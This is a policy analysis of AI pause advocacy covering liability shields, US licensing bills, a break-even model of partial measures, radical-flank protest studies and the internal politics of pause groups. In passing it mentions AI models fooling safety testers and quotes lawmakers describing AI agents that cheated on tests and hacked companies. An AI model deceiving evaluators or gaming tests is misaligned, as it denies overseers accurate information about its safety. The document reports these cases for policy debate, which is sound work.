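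A legislature can also shield AI developers from liability directly, as an early draft of California's SB 813 would have done for certified developers. Weil's main precedent is a 2005 federal law that protects gun makers and dealers from liability for crimes people commit with their products. Congress passed it to stop people from using lawsuits as an indirect form of gun control. If liability effectively slowed AI development, AI companies would have good reason to ask for similar protection.

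A milder liability shield excuses any company that follows industry practice. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic accepted that a developer should be liable if its safety plan fell short of best practices and this contributed to a catastrophe. Weil objects that nobody has solved AI safety, so a developer could follow every best practice and still release a dangerous model. Under Anthropic's rule, that developer would owe nothing, even though waiting might have been more responsible.

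None of the federal proposals is likely to pass quickly, even with Democrats in control of Congress from January 2027. *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and that Democrats are divided on liability and licensing. President Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* reports that he has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal limits on AI.

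### Copyright as a cost

PauseAI would also ban developers from training AI on copyrighted material. How much this slowed them would depend on whether copyright owners could sell permission. If they could, training would become more expensive, and the largest companies could most easily pay. If they could not, developers would have to rely on old books, public documents, and text that they commissioned or generated themselves. This would give them a strong reason to find methods that need less data, so the delay might not last. The ban would not affect models that companies had already trained. It would also raise costs for harmless systems as well as dangerous ones, since the developer of a translation program would need copyrighted text just as much as the developer of a system that could escape human control.

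### Who applies, and who has to prove what

Some proposals described as licensing require a company to show that its model is safe before it can proceed, while others let the company proceed unless the government finds a danger.

| Proposal | Who needs permission, and when | Who has to prove what | If nobody can show the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations must join a testing programme before release | The government looks for risks and the developer cooperates | The developer may release it |
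| Center for AI Policy's model legislation | Developers of "high-concern" systems, for hardware, training, weights and deployment | The applicant makes the case for each permit | Officials can refuse |
| PauseAI's proposal | Developers of models above a set size, for training and deployment | Beyond GPT-4, someone must guarantee safety | Nobody may train it |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Developers of advanced models, for development and deployment | The company needs authorisation under rules that a new department would write | The department can refuse |
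| Jayapal's charter framework | AI companies need a charter, and high-risk systems need approval before release | The company shows that the system is safe | The company may not release it |
| FRONTIER Act | No developer needs a licence | The government must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Development continues |

Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy would set up a programme to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control and deception. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who refused, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

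The bill does not set a pass mark for models. The department would send the developer a report on its model's risks, and a developer that had cooperated could then release the model whatever the report contained. Reason nevertheless describes the bill as requiring "testing and approval before deployment", and Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calls it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball's fear has some basis, because officials might delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material. But the bill as written belongs with the disclosure laws, though it would give the government much more information than they do. A company could also use an untested model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company.

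The bill is unusual because it would require officials to propose stronger measures by a deadline, whereas supporters of a gradual approach often hope that disclosure will lead to them. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended licensing requirements and proposals for monitoring AI hardware. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, and update the plan every year.

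Congress would still have to act on the plan. The department could not change which models the bill covers without a vote in Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that campaigned for federal safety legislation, published a much stricter model bill in April 2024. This licensing bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created an agency to sort AI systems into tiers. Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would initially have faced no restrictions. Above that threshold, developers would have had to register their training plans and test their models every month. A developer would have had to pause training and report it if the model scored 80% or more on any of certain benchmarks.

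To continue, the developer would have needed a permit for a "high-concern" system. It would have had to explain why the model's intended capabilities were safe, and what it would do if the model developed differently than predicted. Three randomly chosen officials would have judged the application, normally within 60 days. Narrow systems such as weather forecasters could have used a form of less than two pages. The agency could also have required insurance, and developers would have faced strict liability, so the bill combined most of the measures in this section. It would also have allowed the president to declare an emergency of up to a year and impose a general moratorium.

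Under the bill, training a system after officials had refused a permit was a felony, but using or improving a frontier model without a permit was otherwise only a misdemeanour. A developer with a weak case for a permit might therefore have been safer not applying.

The more recent Sanders and Casar bill would require approval both to develop and to deploy an advanced model, and its new department could order dangerous systems offline. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the bill as still in committee. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework of October 2026 would license companies as well as models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every charter would need renewal after ten years, and a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter. Congress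 could therefore block such a company by not voting.

The FRONTIER Act, at the other end of the range, would license the independent organisations that assess AI companies but would not require developers to hold licences. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". To use this power effectively, officials would have to recognise the danger in time. The Senate negotiators were considering an option in between. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

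### When a licence becomes a halt

A licensing requirement becomes a halt when no applicant can meet the standard, as with the guarantee of safety that PauseAI demands. The Center for AI Policy's bill had a similar rule for its top tier of "extremely high-concern" systems. In setting the requirements for deploying them, the agency would have considered whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system would reliably do what people intended. Nobody can supply such proof for current frontier models, so if the agency had required it, the permit system would have kept these models off the market.

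A licensing system can delay development even if developers could meet its standard. The Sanders and Casar bill would keep advanced development paused until the new department had issued its rules, so a department that was slow, short of staff or deliberately obstructive could prolong the pause without refusing any applications. A president who wanted faster development could have the department write lenient rules within weeks. Pause groups therefore have reason to care about who is appointed to run the department as well as the text of the law.

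The history of nuclear power suggests that strict licensing rules can drastically slow an industry without a ban. Weil writes that the Price-Anderson Act, together with safety regulations that Congress strengthened in 1974, "almost entirely stifled nuclear energy development". He does not want to repeat this with AI, and he thinks the approach could not work the same way. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so a company can in principle meet the regulator's demands. He argues that no rules could ensure the safety of advanced AI except a global ban above some level of capability.

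If Weil is right, a licensing agency has two choices above that level. It can refuse every application, which amounts to a halt, or it can approve models without knowing that they are safe. Weil sees this as a reason to prefer liability. A pause group can instead see it as a reason to ask for a licence with a standard that developers cannot yet meet, which is roughly PauseAI's position. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute have proposed looser licences. ControlAI's would require plans that developers could probably produce, and the Future of Life Institute's would not restrict training. MIRI would license only training runs below the level at which its treaty would ban them.

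PauseAI US asks for safeguards and a pause above a computing threshold, which does not commit it to any of these licensing schemes. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, so a licence that developers could eventually obtain would do little to advance its goal.

### Unreliable tests and friendly regulators

Licensing depends on tests, which are much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. For an official to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses, testers would need to see about three million uses without a fault. Even that would prove little if the model could fool its testers. PauseAI's proposal warns that relying entirely on such evaluations is "not enough".

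Unreliable tests lead to refusals if the developer has the burden of proving its model safe, and to approvals if the government has to prove it dangerous. Unreliability is therefore a strong objection to the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which officials could use only after finding a danger. People who want a halt would hardly object to PauseAI's licence on this ground, but it is a serious objection for people who want AI's benefits soon, because the agency might keep a harmless model off the market for years.

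Libertarian critics object to requiring permission at all. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the Center for AI Policy's bill an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication before a court has found it unlawful. American courts would have to decide whether an AI model counts as speech. If they decided that it did, a law requiring a licence to publish a model's weights would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than one that made developers pay for harm afterwards.

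The other common objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that supervises it. The Center for AI Policy tried to prevent this in its bill by barring senior officials from owning AI stocks, from having worked at a frontier company in the previous three years, and from lobbying for three years after leaving. These rules would also have excluded many of the people who understood frontier training best. The bill would also have favored established companies, because the agency would have considered an applicant's resources and reputation, and a famous company might have beaten a start-up with a safer design.

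Regulatory capture could lead an agency to exclude newcomers or to approve dangerous models. Critics who care about competition worry mostly about the exclusion of newcomers. For advocates of a halt, fewer frontier developers may even help, since inspectors would have fewer companies to watch. They have much more reason to worry about the approval of a dangerous model, because its developer could answer critics by pointing to the licence.

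Liability is harder for an industry to capture, because different judges and juries decide each case and any victim can bring one. But the gun industry did not need to influence individual courts after Congress passed the 2005 law protecting it. Hawley has opposed letting AI companies write their own regulations and exempting them from antitrust law. His objection to companies writing their own regulations also applies to licensing, because an agency judging frontier models will need technical advice, and much of the expertise is inside the companies applying for licenses.

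## Whether partial measures help or hurt a larger demand

Most proposed measures are far weaker than a licence that nobody can obtain, and there is only indirect evidence on whether they make a halt more or less likely. Psychologists have tested how people react to radical groups and to small policies, mostly in climate politics. There are also historical cases where a partial measure led to a stricter one or was adopted instead. How much these effects matter depends on what a measure achieves by itself.

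### A break-even calculation

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a halt and 5% with one, and a halt has a 10% chance of happening. These figures are only illustrative. The overall chance of catastrophe is then:

(0.10 × 5%) + (0.90 × 20%) = 18.5%

Now suppose an intermediate measure cuts the 20% to 19%. If the chance of a halt stays at 10%, the overall risk falls to 17.6%. But if the measure makes a halt less likely, some or all of that gain disappears. Writing *h* for the new chance of a halt, the measure breaks even when:

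5*h* + 19(1 − *h*) = 18.5, so *h* = 0.5 ÷ 14, or about 3.6%

The measure is therefore worth having unless it lowers the chance of a halt by more than about 6.4 percentage points, which is nearly two-thirds of the original 10%. The answer changes quickly with the strength of the measure:

| Risk without a halt, after the measure | Largest acceptable fall in the chance of a halt |
|---|---|
| 19.99% | 0.06 points |
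| 19.9% | 0.6 points |
| 19.5% | 3.1 points |
| 19% | 6.4 points |
| 18.5% | 10 points |

In the last row, the measure is as valuable as the whole chance of a halt. In the first row, it achieves so little that even slight political harm outweighs it. Political help matters just as much. Each percentage point added to the chance of a halt cuts the overall risk by about 0.15 points, so a law that lowers the 20% risk to 19.9% could do more good by making a halt slightly more likely than through its requirements for developers.

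The chance of a halt without the measure also matters. If it is below about 6.7%, a measure that cuts the risk from 20% to 19% is worth having even if it rules out a halt. Someone who thinks there is too little time to get a halt should therefore worry less about reducing the chance of one and more about whether the measure works.

People who expect catastrophe lose more if a halt becomes less likely. If the risk without a halt is 90%, a measure that cuts it to 89% is worth having only if it lowers the chance of a halt by less than about 1.1 percentage points. If the measure instead removes a twentieth of the risk, as in the original example, it cuts 90% to 85.5% and the limit is about 5 points. Pessimists have good reason to reject a weak law if they think it would hardly affect the danger they fear most.

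A disclosure law could also reduce risk by slowing companies down. Elmore has pointed to the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires assessments before certain projects go ahead. She cites an estimate that federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete one. But California's SB 53 is unlikely to cause similar delays, because it does not make a developer wait for the state to read its safety framework.

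### Radical tactics and radical demands

People who hope that demanding a pause will make audits look moderate, and people who fear it will discredit audits, are both predicting a radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this effect. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical agenda, and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. The description of the second group, which was moderate, never changed.

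In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. When one group used radical tactics, such as dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails, average support for a second, moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 when the first group protested peacefully. The second experiment asked 1,656 people about climate groups. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 when the other activists damaged property and threw stones at cars, and 69.3 when they held marches and teach-ins. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

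A radical agenda did not significantly increase support for the moderate group in either the climate or the animal rights experiment. In the climate experiment, some participants read about a group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and others about one that wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years. The two sets of participants differed by only about half a point out of 100 in their support for the moderate group, a difference easily explained by chance. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda made people identify somewhat more with the moderate group, but the climate experiment did not replicate this.

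This distinction matters for PauseAI, which makes a far-reaching demand but holds what da Rui and Fournes call "mainstream-coded" protests. If the results carry over to AI, PauseAI's demand for a pause would neither help nor harm the public standing of a group that wants audits. That would contradict both supporters who expect the demand to make audits more acceptable and critics who expect it to make them less so. The results may not apply to Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience, because the radical groups in the experiments went as far as violence.

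The experiments also made participants more likely to contrast the groups, because they read about one straight after the other. Simpson and colleagues warn that people might instead blend the groups together if they heard about them weeks apart, or if opponents deliberately linked them. AI companies' allies have an obvious reason to link them. Da Rui and Fournes say parts of the industry already try to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants.

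### Just Stop Oil and later studies

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, looked for a radical flank effect during a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

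However, the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, and the COP27 climate summit took place at the same time. Support for climate policies also rose, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. A pause group's allies might likewise gain supporters without gaining support for their bills.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that surveys around real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent". It finds that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against Britain's net-zero policies and helped force politicians to discuss new oil and gas licences. The group's main demand, an end to new licences, was itself an intermediate measure because it would leave existing oil fields running. When the group gave up disruptive protest in 2025,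 it said it had won that demand.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a much larger experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate group. They reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protests caused larger reductions.

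Other experiments suggest that radical tactics may reduce support for the activists but not for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics alienated people from the protesters but did not measurably reduce support for the wider cause. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports one experiment with 485 participants about a British university's catering and another with 455 about fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the catering experiment, but only reduced support for the radicals in the fracking one.

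Moderates may have some control over whether a radical flank helps them. *They’re going too far*, a preprint on an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, reports that a moderate climate group gained from a radical flank only if it distanced itself from the radicals' actions. Groups that want audits could apply this finding by criticising Stop AI's methods. It is less clear that they would gain by criticising PauseAI, whose methods are much like their own.

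Any gain may also be brief and depend on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the month after coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, articles became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future alone would predict. Comments also became more favourable at left-leaning outlets, but less favourable at right-leaning ones. The gains did not last. An AI bill in the United States usually needs votes from both parties, so gaining support on one side while losing it on the other could leave the bill's sponsors worse off.

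### When a small measure displaces a large one

Critics of weak AI laws fear that legislators will pass one and lose interest in anything stronger. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested a similar idea in 2019. Their strong policy was a carbon tax, and their weak one was a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan by default.

In the first of six experiments, 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer. Only 55% did when they could also choose the nudge, even though they were free to choose both. That experiment had only 201 participants. In a repeat with 800, support fell by about eight points, which was too little to rule out chance in either version of the question.

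A third experiment, with 802 participants, tested whether people simply disliked choosing two policies at once. Adding the energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. Adding a nudge about retirement savings made no difference. People seemed to treat the small energy policy as a substitute for the large one because both addressed the same problem.

People with policy expertise showed the same effect. In an experiment with graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the carbon tax if the researchers asked about it first, but only 59% if they asked about the nudge first. More than half of these graduates had held jobs that influenced policy.

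The effect depended on the order of the questions. In a separate experiment with 1,208 members of the public, support for the tax was 61% when the tax came first and 43% when the nudge came first. Support for the nudge was about the same in either order. This favours telling a legislator about the larger demand, the halt, before asking for the smaller one, the audit law.

In the last experiment, 60% supported the tax after considering the nudge in the usual way, but 72% did when the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. The nudge remained about as popular as before. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Ho concluded that realistic expectations would let governments use nudges without undermining stronger policies. The equivalent for a pause group is to say plainly that a disclosure law will not stop a dangerous training run.

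In the third experiment, the nudge reduced support for the tax by about two-fifths. If a weak AI law reduced the chance of a halt by the same proportion, that chance would fall from the 10% in the earlier calculation to 5.8%. Passing the law would still be worthwhile if it cut the no-halt risk from 20% to 19%, but not if it cut it only to 19.9%. This comparison is rough because nobody knows how much public support affects the chance of a halt.

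The experiments also measured hypothetical choices made in a single sitting. A real law can create an agency, bring incidents to light and give campaigners experience, any of which might increase demand for stronger rules. Illinois lawmakers, for instance, required audits after California and New York had mandated only disclosure. This shows that legislators can go further after a modest law passes, though one such sequence doesn't disprove displacement.

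Support for the tax fell by 26 points when the researchers emphasised that it would make transport and heating more expensive, about three times the effect of making a nudge available in the same experiment. Voters' fears of losing jobs or useful products may therefore reduce support for a halt more than a transparency law would.

### Polls and the missing AI experiment

No known published experiment has tested whether hearing a demand for an AI pause changes support for milder regulation, or whether hearing a demand for milder regulation changes support for a pause. In polls, including the Future of Life Institute's, respondents mostly answer questions about each policy separately, so they do not have to choose between them.

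Support for a pause also varies from poll to poll. In the week after the 2023 open letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the poll and found 51%. A gap this large could easily hide the effect of a campaign message if researchers compared results from different polls.

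Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read a call for a halt, a call for audits, or something unrelated, and then asking whether they support each policy. If about half the public supported audits to begin with, the researchers would need roughly 2,450 people in each of the three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of four percentage points. That is about 7,400 people in total, fewer than took part in the French protest experiment.

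Such a test would still be weak evidence about legislators, who respond to donors, party leaders and companies as well as voters. Researchers could run a smaller version with legislative staff to see whether a group's support for a halt makes staff less willing to meet with the group about an audit bill.

### The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties are the most encouraging precedent for starting with partial measures. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require cuts in any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve, by the late 1990s, their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 they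 agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 moved the deadline to 1996.

The Montreal Protocol made its limits easier to tighten by requiring regular scientific reviews and letting a large enough majority of countries speed up cuts in chemicals it already covered. The new limits would bind every member without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower a computing threshold. But the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs from the start, so later decisions only had to change the amounts and dates. The earlier Vienna Convention required countries to cooperate, and requiring them to make cuts took a separate treaty. Moving from AI disclosure to a halt would probably take a new law too.

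Chemical companies could also hope to sell substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits. For an AI company, the equivalent substitute would be an equally capable system without the danger, which pause groups say nobody knows how to build.

The climate treaties show that starting with a framework is not enough. Governments began with a framework for climate, as they had for ozone, by adopting the UN climate convention of 1992, but global emissions were far higher three decades later. The outcomes may differ because of the cost of substitutes, the number of industries affected or the strength of the evidence, so the ozone case can't show that the first weak treaty caused the later strict ones.

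Even the successful ozone agreements took five years to get from a framework to an agreed phase-out, and eleven to reach the final deadline for industrialised countries. The delay did damage, but the ozone layer could still recover. People who expect superintelligence within a few years could copy the Montreal Protocol's rules for tightening limits, but they might not have as much time to use them.

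### The Partial Test Ban

Nuclear testing is a less encouraging example. In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The three governments then tried to negotiate a complete ban, but disagreed about inspecting one another's territory.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was a compromise that fell short of a full ban on nuclear tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. To reassure military leaders and senators, President Kennedy's administration promised to continue a strong underground testing programme, so the effort to pass the partial ban strengthened the US commitment to such tests.

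The treaty also removed the harm that had alarmed the public most. Parents had feared radioactive fallout in their children's milk, and public campaigning weakened once most atmospheric testing stopped. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. An AI law could have a similar effect if it stopped chatbots from harming children but let companies keep training more dangerous systems in private. Voters might see fewer reasons to worry while the risk of losing control of AI increased.

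Campaigners may still have been right to support the 1963 treaty. Without it, governments might have agreed on nothing and kept spreading fallout. In the break-even calculation, the treaty's large direct benefit could have outweighed a delay to a complete ban. An AI disclosure law with little direct benefit would be much harder to justify if it delayed a pause.

The comparison also fails because pause groups fear that one unrestricted training run could end civilisation, which no single underground nuclear test could do. Decades of underground testing did help countries build better weapons, but if pause groups are right, leaving private training legal for another 33 years would be far worse than the compromise governments made in 1963.

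### Bigger cages or no cages

Animal advocates have debated reform versus abolition for decades. The legal scholar Gary Francione argues that welfare reforms make people more comfortable about using animals while leaving animals as property. He wants advocates to demand an end to animal use. Reformers reply that animals are suffering now and that abolition is a long way off.

California voters have since required more space for egg-laying hens, in 2008, and banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, in 2018. But the state did not move towards banning egg farming, and Americans still eat about as much meat per person as they did before the first vote. Francione's supporters can say that reform made people complacent, while reformers can say that abolition never had a chance. The record fits both explanations, because nobody knows what would have happened in California if advocates had demanded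 only abolition.

Radical groups may help reformers by putting pressure on companies. The Humane League uses protests and negotiations to win commitments from food companies, while the more radical Direct Action Everywhere has broken into farms to rescue and film animals. Elmore argues that companies make concessions when refusing looks worse, and she wants similar outside pressure on AI companies. Simpson and colleagues used surveys to test what the public thinks of activist groups, so their results don't show whether this pressure works on managers.

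The two causes also differ because a hen benefits from leaving a cage even if animal farming is never abolished, whereas an AI disclosure law prevents a catastrophe only if it changes what developers or governments do in time. California's 2008 cage law did not take effect until 2015 but could still help every hen that came after, while an AI law with the same seven-year delay would come too late to prevent a catastrophe in the fifth year.

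## How pause groups decide what to endorse

Nobody has reliable numbers for the break-even calculation, but pause groups still have to respond when a bill's supporters ask for their endorsement. PauseAI has published the most about how it makes decisions. PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are not known to publish checklists for judging bills, scorecards of legislators' votes or lists of candidates they endorse.

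### Who speaks for PauseAI

Until December 2025, about twenty people led PauseAI, though different ones attended each meeting. Da Rui and Fournes write that a small professional team then replaced them. PauseAI's organisation page lists Fournes as chief executive, alongside an organising director and a communications director. These three executives set strategy and allocate money. A board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes. An advisory council of experienced volunteers meets monthly and can challenge the executives' ideas, but must respect their decisions.

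PauseAI's charter, adopted in March 2026, describes a federation of local groups and chapters that share a mission, values and a message but have a lot of autonomy. Chapters may add to PauseAI's shared public positions but may not contradict them. The central organisation can revoke a chapter's licence to use the PauseAI name, and in mid-2026 it was also taking control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on. It pays the directors of the chapters it considers most important. It has less financial hold over the French chapter, which has its own payroll and more than a hundred paying members.

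PauseAI expects its national chapters to adapt a global strategy, though an earlier version of its organisation page said they were responsible for national strategy. Chapters can still act on their own initiative. For example, the German chapter issued a statement, signed by 152 professors, asking its government to support "red lines" for AI. A chapter could probably back a national law in the same way without committing the whole federation.

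None of the three executives works mainly on policy. Da Rui and Fournes write, "We don't typically write policy," and list a policy director among the people they would hire with about $1 million a year. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023. Its funding plans call for a director with expertise in international law who would help with its proposals and teach volunteers to lobby. Until PauseAI can afford one, it has to judge complicated bills without a senior specialist. It records who made each significant decision and why, but keeps these records internal, so outsiders cannot see how it reached a position.

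### PauseAI US and the split

PauseAI US had three employees in mid-2026: Holly Elmore, organising director Felix De Simone and a fundraiser. One of them said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts.

On a donations page, PauseAI US predicts that most of its positive impact will come from shifting what is politically acceptable and "making more moderate AI Safety measures more possible". This gives it a reason to welcome laws weaker than a pause, but not a way to choose which ones to support. The prediction depends on a radical demand helping moderates, an effect that did not appear in the experiments on climate and animal rights groups.

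Elmore used to be careful about speaking for PauseAI US. By 2026, according to a critic who quoted her in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's essay, she had written that her tweets "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince". Her tweets could represent that worldview without stating the group's position on a particular bill.

Later in 2026, PauseAI emailed its supporters that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". In the email, which readers quote in the discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Some readers agreed and said Elmore's style had put them off joining. Others replied that a movement has to be able to judge the character of people it believes are endangering everyone.

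The quoted passages concern conduct rather than legislation, but the split between PauseAI and PauseAI US also matters for endorsements. Neither organisation can commit the other to a position, and their names are similar enough that a legislator who sees "PauseAI" on a letter today could easily credit the wrong one. Their work also overlapped in 2024, when PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, was helping to oversee a PauseAI US project.

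### What the other groups have published

ControlAI, MIRI and FLI have explained their strategies, but not who approves their endorsements. ControlAI's habit of picking the most ambitious goal it can measure comes closest to a rule. MIRI's reluctance to campaign for compromise bills is only a general preference, and FLI's 2023 scorecard rated companies' safety policies, not legislation.

### What tax law allows

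US tax law limits lobbying by 501(c)(3) charities, which include PauseAI US, MIRI and FLI. A charity can choose a fixed limit on its lobbying spending, set at 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission each year and 15% of the next $500,000. The percentage keeps falling as mission spending rises, and the limit never exceeds $1 million a year. The charity can spend at most a quarter of its limit on urging the public to contact legislators. Charities that don't choose this option have no fixed limit, but lobbying may not be a substantial part of what they do.

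Under the fixed limit, a charity that spends $600,000 a year could spend up to $115,000 on lobbying, including up to $28,750 on appeals to the public. Asking a legislator to vote for a particular bill counts as lobbying, but explaining the dangers of AI without taking a view on legislation does not.

PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024) shows how this affected one early plan. Volunteers would send books, a letter and a booklet of legislative ideas to about 600 politicians, including every member of Congress. They would leave out draft legislation and take care "to not step over the line into actual lobbying". PauseAI US has since lobbied Congress directly. If it has chosen the fixed limit, relying on volunteers would help, because that limit applies to money spent and volunteers are unpaid.

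Signing a letter of support takes little staff time, so the limits on lobbying are unlikely to explain why a group isn't on a bill's list of supporters. The rule on elections is much stricter, since a 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose any candidate, however little it would spend. To endorse candidates, its leaders would need a separate organisation under different tax rules. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, has a separate Action Fund for lobbying.

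These limits do not apply to PauseAI's central organisation, which is a Dutch foundation. It reports having had Dutch charity status since February 2024, so it must still serve the public interest. PauseAI's French chapter has collected AI safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections, which let voters compare the candidates without the chapter having to choose between them.

### Funders and bill sponsors

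Da Rui and Fournes expected PauseAI's money to run out in October 2026, and a group in that position has good reason to consider how donors will react to an endorsement. In the discussion of the split, one commenter claims that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety work, had refused to pay for any advocacy. Another says big funders avoided PauseAI because they disliked PauseAI US. Neither claim is confirmed, and neither involves a funder telling a group what to say about a bill.

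Winning over donors also takes time. In the fundraising post *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a pause campaigner complains about the hours spent answering "very demanding questions" from effective altruists, who try to give where their money will do the most good. The campaigner did well in their donation election but won no prize money, and decided to stop trying to persuade them. A group that depends on small donors may feel freer to offend large ones, but it has to keep supporters who joined for a clear demand.

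The sponsors of a bill choose their allies too. They may not want a pause group on their list of supporters if opponents could use its name to portray an audit requirement as the first step to a ban. Bad publicity makes this more likely. After an attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman in April 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) called the groups "anti-AI groups facing questions". A cautious sponsor might avoid groups with that kind of coverage even if the groups had nothing to do with the attack.

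No sponsor is known to have asked a pause group to stay off a bill's list of supporters, and some sponsors now sound rather like pause campaigners. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), by the lead lawmakers behind three state laws, describes AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked companies, and calls this behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Legislators who write this way risk less by accepting a pause group's support, though they still need votes from colleagues who don't write this way.

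### Partners with other worries

In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI organised the march with groups that focus on the present harms of AI, and calls it the largest AI safety protest up to then. Da Rui and Fournes report that at a citizens' assembly afterwards, people who had joined because of present harms came to demand a pause "of their own accord". This is the organisers' own account, and the participants were not a neutral sample, since they had just marched behind placards demanding a pause.

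Da Rui and Fournes worry about influence in the other direction, and list "capture/drift" among the ways their movement could fail, along with a reputation for opposing technology in general. Their safeguards are the charter, the revocable licence, a code of conduct and central handling of national press requests. They also refuse to associate with general anti-AI sentiment. A commenter on their essay said PauseAI's British campaigning already seemed much less focused on extinction than the Australian chapter's.

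People with different objections to AI can protest together more easily than they can agree on a bill. A pause would help both illustrators worried about their incomes and people worried about AI escaping human control, because it would slow the systems that concern each group. But a register of large training runs would not help illustrators, and copyright payments would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Pause groups may therefore find it easier to build a broad coalition behind a pause, their most radical demand, than behind modest safety measures. PauseAI's proposed ban on training with copyrighted material is one of the few intermediate measures that would appeal to both groups.

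The Future of Life Institute accommodates supporters with different views by asking them to sign a very short statement and letting them add their own reasons. Among the signatories it quotes, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that would "groom our kids", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the statement is not a ban or moratorium in the ordinary sense. This approach works for a statement of principle, but a bill has to define what it forbids, and signatories who disagree about whether they have asked for a ban might not support the same definition.

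### Data-centre moratoria

Opponents of data centres are the largest group of possible allies. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, a Common Dreams opinion piece by campaigners, counts more than 500 organisations that want a national moratorium. It cites a September poll in which 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their own communities. It also calls for a ban on superintelligence, so some of these campaigners are willing to adopt the pause groups' cause.

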